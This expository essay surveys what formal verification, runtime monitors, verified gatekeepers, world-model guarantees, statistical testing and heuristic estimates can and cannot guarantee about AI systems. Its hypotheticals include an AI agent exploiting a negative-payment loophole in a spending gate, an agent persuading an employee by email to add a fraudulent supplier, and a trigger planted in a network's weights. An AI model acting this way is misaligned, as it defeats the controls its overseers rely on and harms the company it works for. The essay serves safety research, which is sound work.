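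Changes this small don't turn one sentence into another, because replacing even one word fragment with its nearest neighbour would move the numbers at least fourteen times as far as a change of 0.002. So each proof covers only one real sentence, plus slightly altered versions of its numbers that no text produces. Such a proof may help researchers understand what a head does, but it doesn't protect a model against a user who types a different sentence.

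The method also becomes slower and less precise on larger models. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, it certified 41.1 per cent of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. A search for counterexamples found none in 90.9 per cent of cases, so the property could hold in more than twice as many cases as the method certified. The results for deeper layers are not full proofs, because they rely on an error estimate from random samples, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues multiply by 1.5 or 2 for safety. They found no counterexamples in 450 further tests and offer a looser bound that doesn't depend on sampling.

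Current language models are far larger. Kimi K2, an openly available model from 2025, has about a trillion weights, roughly 2,800 times as many as GPT-2 medium and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer in the competition. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that constraint solvers and abstract interpretation still work only on small networks, but predicts that recent progress will eventually allow proofs of individual properties for models with billions of weights.

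Better tools alone could not prove that an AI system won't harm people, because nobody can yet define such harm precisely enough. Großmann adds that people disagree about what they want from AI systems and change their minds, partly because of the systems themselves, so even a precise specification could become outdated.

Some researchers therefore aim for a guarantee about how often a model fails. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) seeks a guaranteed limit on the probability of rare unsafe outputs. Earlier methods could only estimate this probability. Even with such a limit, the model could still produce an unsafe output.

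## What can be guaranteed about an AI system that cannot be verified as a whole?

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never produce a harmful output. But developers can choose which of the programs it writes to run and which of its actions to allow, and they can prove that the software enforcing those choices works. For harms that such software can't detect, they have to rely on estimates of how often the AI system fails.

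### Programs a gatekeeper must admit

The gatekeeper in Pérez-Acle's preprint had to sort an AI assistant's programs into safe and unsafe, which no gatekeeper can do for every program. Most real gatekeepers have an easier job. They must refuse every unsafe program and admit the safe ones that somebody needs, but they can either admit or refuse safe programs that nobody needs.

Let O be the set of programs the gatekeeper must admit, P the set of all safe programs, and A the set it actually admits. The gatekeeper does its job if

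O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

Pérez-Acle's admission theorem states that a gatekeeper that always answers can achieve this exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P. If the gatekeeper is allowed to never answer for some programs, a confirmable set is enough. The proof is short, because a gatekeeper that always answers is a procedure for deciding which programs are in A, and any such procedure can serve as a gatekeeper. The theorem therefore doesn't help find A, but it shows that neither O nor P has to be decidable, as long as a decidable set lies between them.

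In Pérez-Acle's example, the gatekeeper must admit every program that consists of two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it. These programs are all harmless, and the gatekeeper can recognise them from their text, so it can admit them and refuse everything else.

For the property "never divides by zero", a more useful list would contain every program that divides only by written numbers other than zero, as in `x / 7`. This excludes the repaired version of the writer's program, which is safe but divides by `left`. We can extend the list to allow a division that comes directly after a test:

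```
if left != 0:
    pace = 100 / left
```

Here `!=` means "is not equal to". A programmer can now get any program onto the list by putting a test like this before every division. If the original program never divides by zero, every test succeeds and the new program gives the same results but runs slightly slower. The list excludes many safe programs, but for each of them it contains another program that does the same thing.

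For other properties, we lose more. For example, a list of programs that are certain to finish can't cover every useful function that always finishes, as we saw with the interpreter for a total language.

Pérez-Acle measured how much two very crude lists exclude, using all possible machines with three, four and five states. The first list admits only machines that contain no forbidden act. It included 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. The second list, for secrecy, admits only machines that never publish anything. The share of compliant machines it included fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent. Machines this small can be judged exactly, so these losses come from the crudeness of the lists, not from undecidability. On 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, better methods classified 98.2 per cent as safe or unsafe, with no errors.

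A gatekeeper that runs only safe programs can still promise too much. Suppose a company promises to run every safe program that its paying customers submit, but promises nothing to anybody else. The gatekeeper may now refuse safe programs from everyone else, but it still cannot keep the promise. If it could, anybody could confirm that a program is safe by submitting it as a paying customer and waiting for it to run, but no procedure can confirm safety for every safe program.

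The company could instead promise to run every program that arrives with a valid proof of safety, an arrangement known as proof-carrying code. The program's author has to find the proof, and the company only has to check it. Language models can now write long proofs about software, which may make the author's task much easier. Linux's eBPF verifier also checks programs before they run, but it has to find the argument for safety itself.

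### Stopping a program before it acts

The test before each division checks the program while it runs. A monitor does the same from outside the program, intercepting each action before it takes effect and stopping the program if the action would break a rule. It can let the simulation in `combined` continue, forever if necessary, and step in only if the program reaches the last line, so it doesn't have to predict whether `combined` will ever divide by zero.

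In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it has only a record of the program's actions so far and can intervene only by stopping the program. If the monitor stops a program after a certain sequence of actions, it must stop every run that begins with that sequence, so the rule must forbid all of those runs. If a run breaks the rule without completing any such sequence, the monitor never stops it. The monitor can therefore enforce only rules of the form "never complete any of these finite sequences of actions".

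| Rule | Can the monitor enforce it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete a file outside the project folder | Yes | One action breaks the rule |
| Never send a message after reading the salary file | Yes | The monitor can record whether the program has read the file |
| Answer every customer eventually | No | A late answer may still come |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | The rule compares two runs, and the monitor has only one |

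Instead of the last rule, a monitor can enforce a stricter one, such as "never publish anything after reading the secret". This prevents the leak but also blocks harmless reports.

Even a rule of the right form is enforceable only if the monitor can compute when a violation occurs, a requirement Schneider later added with Kevin Hamlen and Greg Morrisett. For example, "Never email anybody a program that can crash" forbids a single kind of action, but to recognise that action, the monitor would have to decide whether the attached program can crash.

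Stopping a program can also do harm. A bank transfer that stops between the withdrawal and the deposit loses the customer's money, and an aircraft needs its control software until it has landed. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. Engineers have to prove that the combination is safe, including that the monitor switches to the backup early enough. For example, a car that travels at 20 metres per second and can slow by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop, so its monitor must start the brakes while at least that much road is left.

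### A gate between an agent and the bank

The same approach works for an AI agent that nobody can verify. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills. The agent has no access to the bank and has to send every request to this function, which is the only part of the system that can move money:

```
spent = 0
def pay(payee, amount):
    global spent
    if payee in approved and spent + amount <= 1000:
        spent = spent + amount
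        send(payee, amount)
```

The company wants to limit each day's payments to £1,000 and to approved suppliers. The line `global spent` lets the function change the running total, which resets to zero every night. It is easy to prove that `spent` never exceeds 1,000, because it starts at 0 and changes only if the new value passes the test. As with the filter that Melo and colleagues proposed, the proof holds whatever model is inside, even one that an attacker controls.

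But the function has a fault. If the agent asks to pay a supplier −5,000 pounds, the request passes the test and `spent` falls to −5,000. Even if the bank rejects the negative payment, the agent can then pay out £6,000 the same day. The theorem about `spent` is still true, but it doesn't limit the money leaving the company's account, which is what the company cares about. Requiring `amount` to be above zero fixes the fault. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a proof doesn't connect the specification to the world.

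The guarantee also requires that the agent has no other way to make payments and cannot change the function, the total or the list of suppliers. The function must finish each request before it starts the next. Otherwise, two requests for £600 could both pass the test before either changed the total.

Even a correct gate receives only a name and an amount, so it cannot check whether the supplier delivered anything or whether the invoice is genuine. The agent could also persuade an employee by email to add a fraudulent supplier to the list. The company could have a second AI system read the invoices and emails, but then part of its protection would depend on a system that nobody has verified.

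Stricter limits on what can pass in or out of an AI system prevent more harm but allow less useful work. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for running AI models in which hardware lets data flow in only one direction and formally verified protocols control what passes between the parts. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends such centres for uses like national security and emergency response.

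Developers can also verify the ordinary software that runs a model. One graphics processor may serve several customers at once, and a fault in this software could reveal one customer's questions to another. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a new project to build software that serves language models and has machine-checked proofs of correctness. Proving that customers' data stay separate doesn't require understanding how the model generates text.

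According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a June 2026 RAND report examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, accepts that formal verification can't remove every risk but argues that securing even the parts people can formally define would leave an AI agent far fewer weaknesses to exploit.

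### Guarantees about a model of the world

The payment gate limits what the agent does to a bank account. A proof that limits physical harm also needs a description of how the world responds to the agent's actions. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems with three components: a world model, which describes the system's surroundings; a safety specification, which states what must not happen; and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

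Suppose an AI system controls the pump of a water tank that holds 100 units. The world model states that each minute the pump adds between 0 and 5 units and the town uses between 1 and 3. The specification is that the tank never overflows. If h is the current level, a gate allows the pump to add u units only if

h + u − 1 ≤ 100,

and otherwise switches the pump off for that minute. The town uses at least 1 unit, so the level never exceeds 100, whatever the AI system requests.

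The town's real use may always be close to 2, so the model is an over-approximation. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for over-approximation where feasible. They require the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification, but not to describe the rest of the world. If the town ever uses no water for a minute while the tank is full, the gate may let the pump add 1 unit, and the tank will overflow even though the proof contains no mistake.

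The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm. Suppose engineers estimate that the town's use falls outside the model on one day in a thousand. The chance of an overflow is then at most 0.1 per cent a day, or about 31 per cent over a year if the days are independent. This limit is only as reliable as the water company's records, and a better proof wouldn't make it more reliable.

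In his 2024 post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that this dependence on the world model undermines the whole approach. He expects people to obtain, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of what an AI system does in the physical world, and only over short periods. He compares the proposal to the models that structural engineers use for bridges and buildings, which are useful for estimating forces and tolerances but which nobody treats as proof that a bridge will stand.

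Dalrymple and colleagues' definition already makes the guarantee relative to the world model, so Dickson's objection doesn't refute it. The disagreement is about whether anyone can write a good enough world model for the most serious dangers. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) considers terrorists who use AI to design a virus and then hire a laboratory to make its DNA, and argues that provably safe infrastructure could stop them. A DNA-making machine could have a verified gate that blocks every sequence on a list of known dangers. But whether a new sequence is dangerous depends on what the virus does in a human body, which nobody can model precisely enough. Restricting the machine to an approved list of sequences would make it useless for much research.

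Omohundro replies that people should design systems that can be formally modelled. Designers would specify a class of adversaries and prove that no adversary in that class can, for example, make the system leak its cryptographic keys. He concedes that this takes a lot of work today, but he expects AI systems to produce verified designs quickly and cheaply. This has begun to happen for software, as the proofs for 123 libraries showed.

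Making proofs easier to produce strengthens Omohundro's case as it applies to computers and other engineered systems, whose parts people can build to match a model. It doesn't help much with Dickson's objection, because more computing won't reveal how a new virus behaves or how people will respond to a message. To be safe, people could build a world model on the assumption that anyone who reads a message from the AI system might then do anything, but then the system could never send a message. Any weaker assumption would be a claim about human behaviour that might be false.

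### Where the British programme stands

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to put these ideas into practice. The initial plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that powerful AI should only be used behind verified gatekeepers.

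Ammann, the programme's director, published a new plan in May 2026. She judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. AI had also progressed faster than expected. ARIA therefore cancelled the part of the programme that was to adapt machine-learning models and moved its £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

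ARIA argues in a 2026 funding call, quoted in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". AI agents search for proofs, and a small checker decides whether they are valid. Ammann notes that the need for trust then falls mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and ARIA's programme funds research on helping people review them.

Researchers may be unable to find a conventional proof for a physical system controlled by a neural network, such as a power grid. They can instead train a second network to calculate a number from the system's state. If they can prove that this number falls at every step until the system reaches a stable state, the system must settle down, much as a loop must end if it has a ranking function.

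The plan also includes monitors that compare what is happening with the world model. In the water tank example, if a meter showed the town using less than 1 unit a minute, the model would no longer hold, and the gate could switch off the pump. This partly answers Dickson, since a wrong model does less harm if somebody notices in time. Monitors wouldn't help against a harm that happens all at once or that no instrument measures.

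### What ten thousand clean tests allow

When nobody can write a specification or a world model, developers can still run the system many times and count the failures. If the system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For 10,000 trials and a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, that is about 5 per cent. A higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time, so if 10,000 trials produce none, developers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most about 3 in 10,000.

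A system with that failure rate would still fail about 300 times in a million uses. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean trials. One failure in the 10,000 trials would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000.

The trials have to be independent. Suppose testers produce 10,000 questions by changing the names and numbers in 100 templates. If the model's success depends only on the template, they have run only 100 independent trials, and the limit is about 3 in 100. The test questions must also resemble those that users will ask, and somebody has to recognise the failures. When developers change the model, the old results guarantee nothing about the new version.

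The limit also does not apply to inputs that an adversary picks. If one question in a billion makes the model do harm, a test of 10,000 random questions will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can ask it repeatedly.

Tests and gates can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. For the agent that pays bills, 10,000 correct test payments would be evidence that its error rate on ordinary invoices is low, and the corrected gate would limit the loss to £1,000 a day even if an attacker forged the invoices.

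### Estimates that a new argument can change

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, is looking for something between a proof and a test. In 2022 its researchers Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a theory of heuristic estimates. To make a heuristic estimate, researchers reason about how a system works and treat quantities as unrelated unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise. The Busy Beaver researchers used this kind of reasoning to estimate the chance that Antihydra ever halts, treating odd and even numbers as if they occurred at random.

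Suppose an AI system does harm only if two of its parts fail on the same input, and each fails on 1 input in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both parts fail on one input in a million, which is 300 times lower than the limit from 10,000 clean tests. Suppose somebody then studies the weights and finds that both parts always fail on one kind of input, which makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs. The estimate rises about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 10,000. The first estimate was reasonable given what people knew at the time, but it was not a guarantee.

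Such estimates could help with the patternless parts of a network's weights, which made the short proofs in the previous section weak. Suppose 10,000 small effects each push the output up or down by 0.01. A short proof has to allow for the worst case, a total of 100. If the directions of the effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is 0.01 × √10,000, which is 1. The estimate fails if the effects are coordinated, for example because whoever trained the network planted a trigger. ARC hopes to develop methods that would find the reason for such coordination in the weights.

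Progress so far has been on small networks. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often transformers of up to four layers produce particular rare outputs. One kind of method extrapolated to rare inputs from the numbers inside the model on ordinary ones. The other searched for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrected the estimate for having favoured them. Both did better than ordinary random sampling, but the search was more accurate. This is a problem for ARC's purposes, because a search works only if it can find the dangerous inputs, and it may miss a well-hidden trigger.

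In January 2026, ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of networks trained on simple tasks, as a challenge for researchers who try to explain how networks work. Each network has fewer than 1,500 weights, while Kimi K2 has over 600 million times as many.
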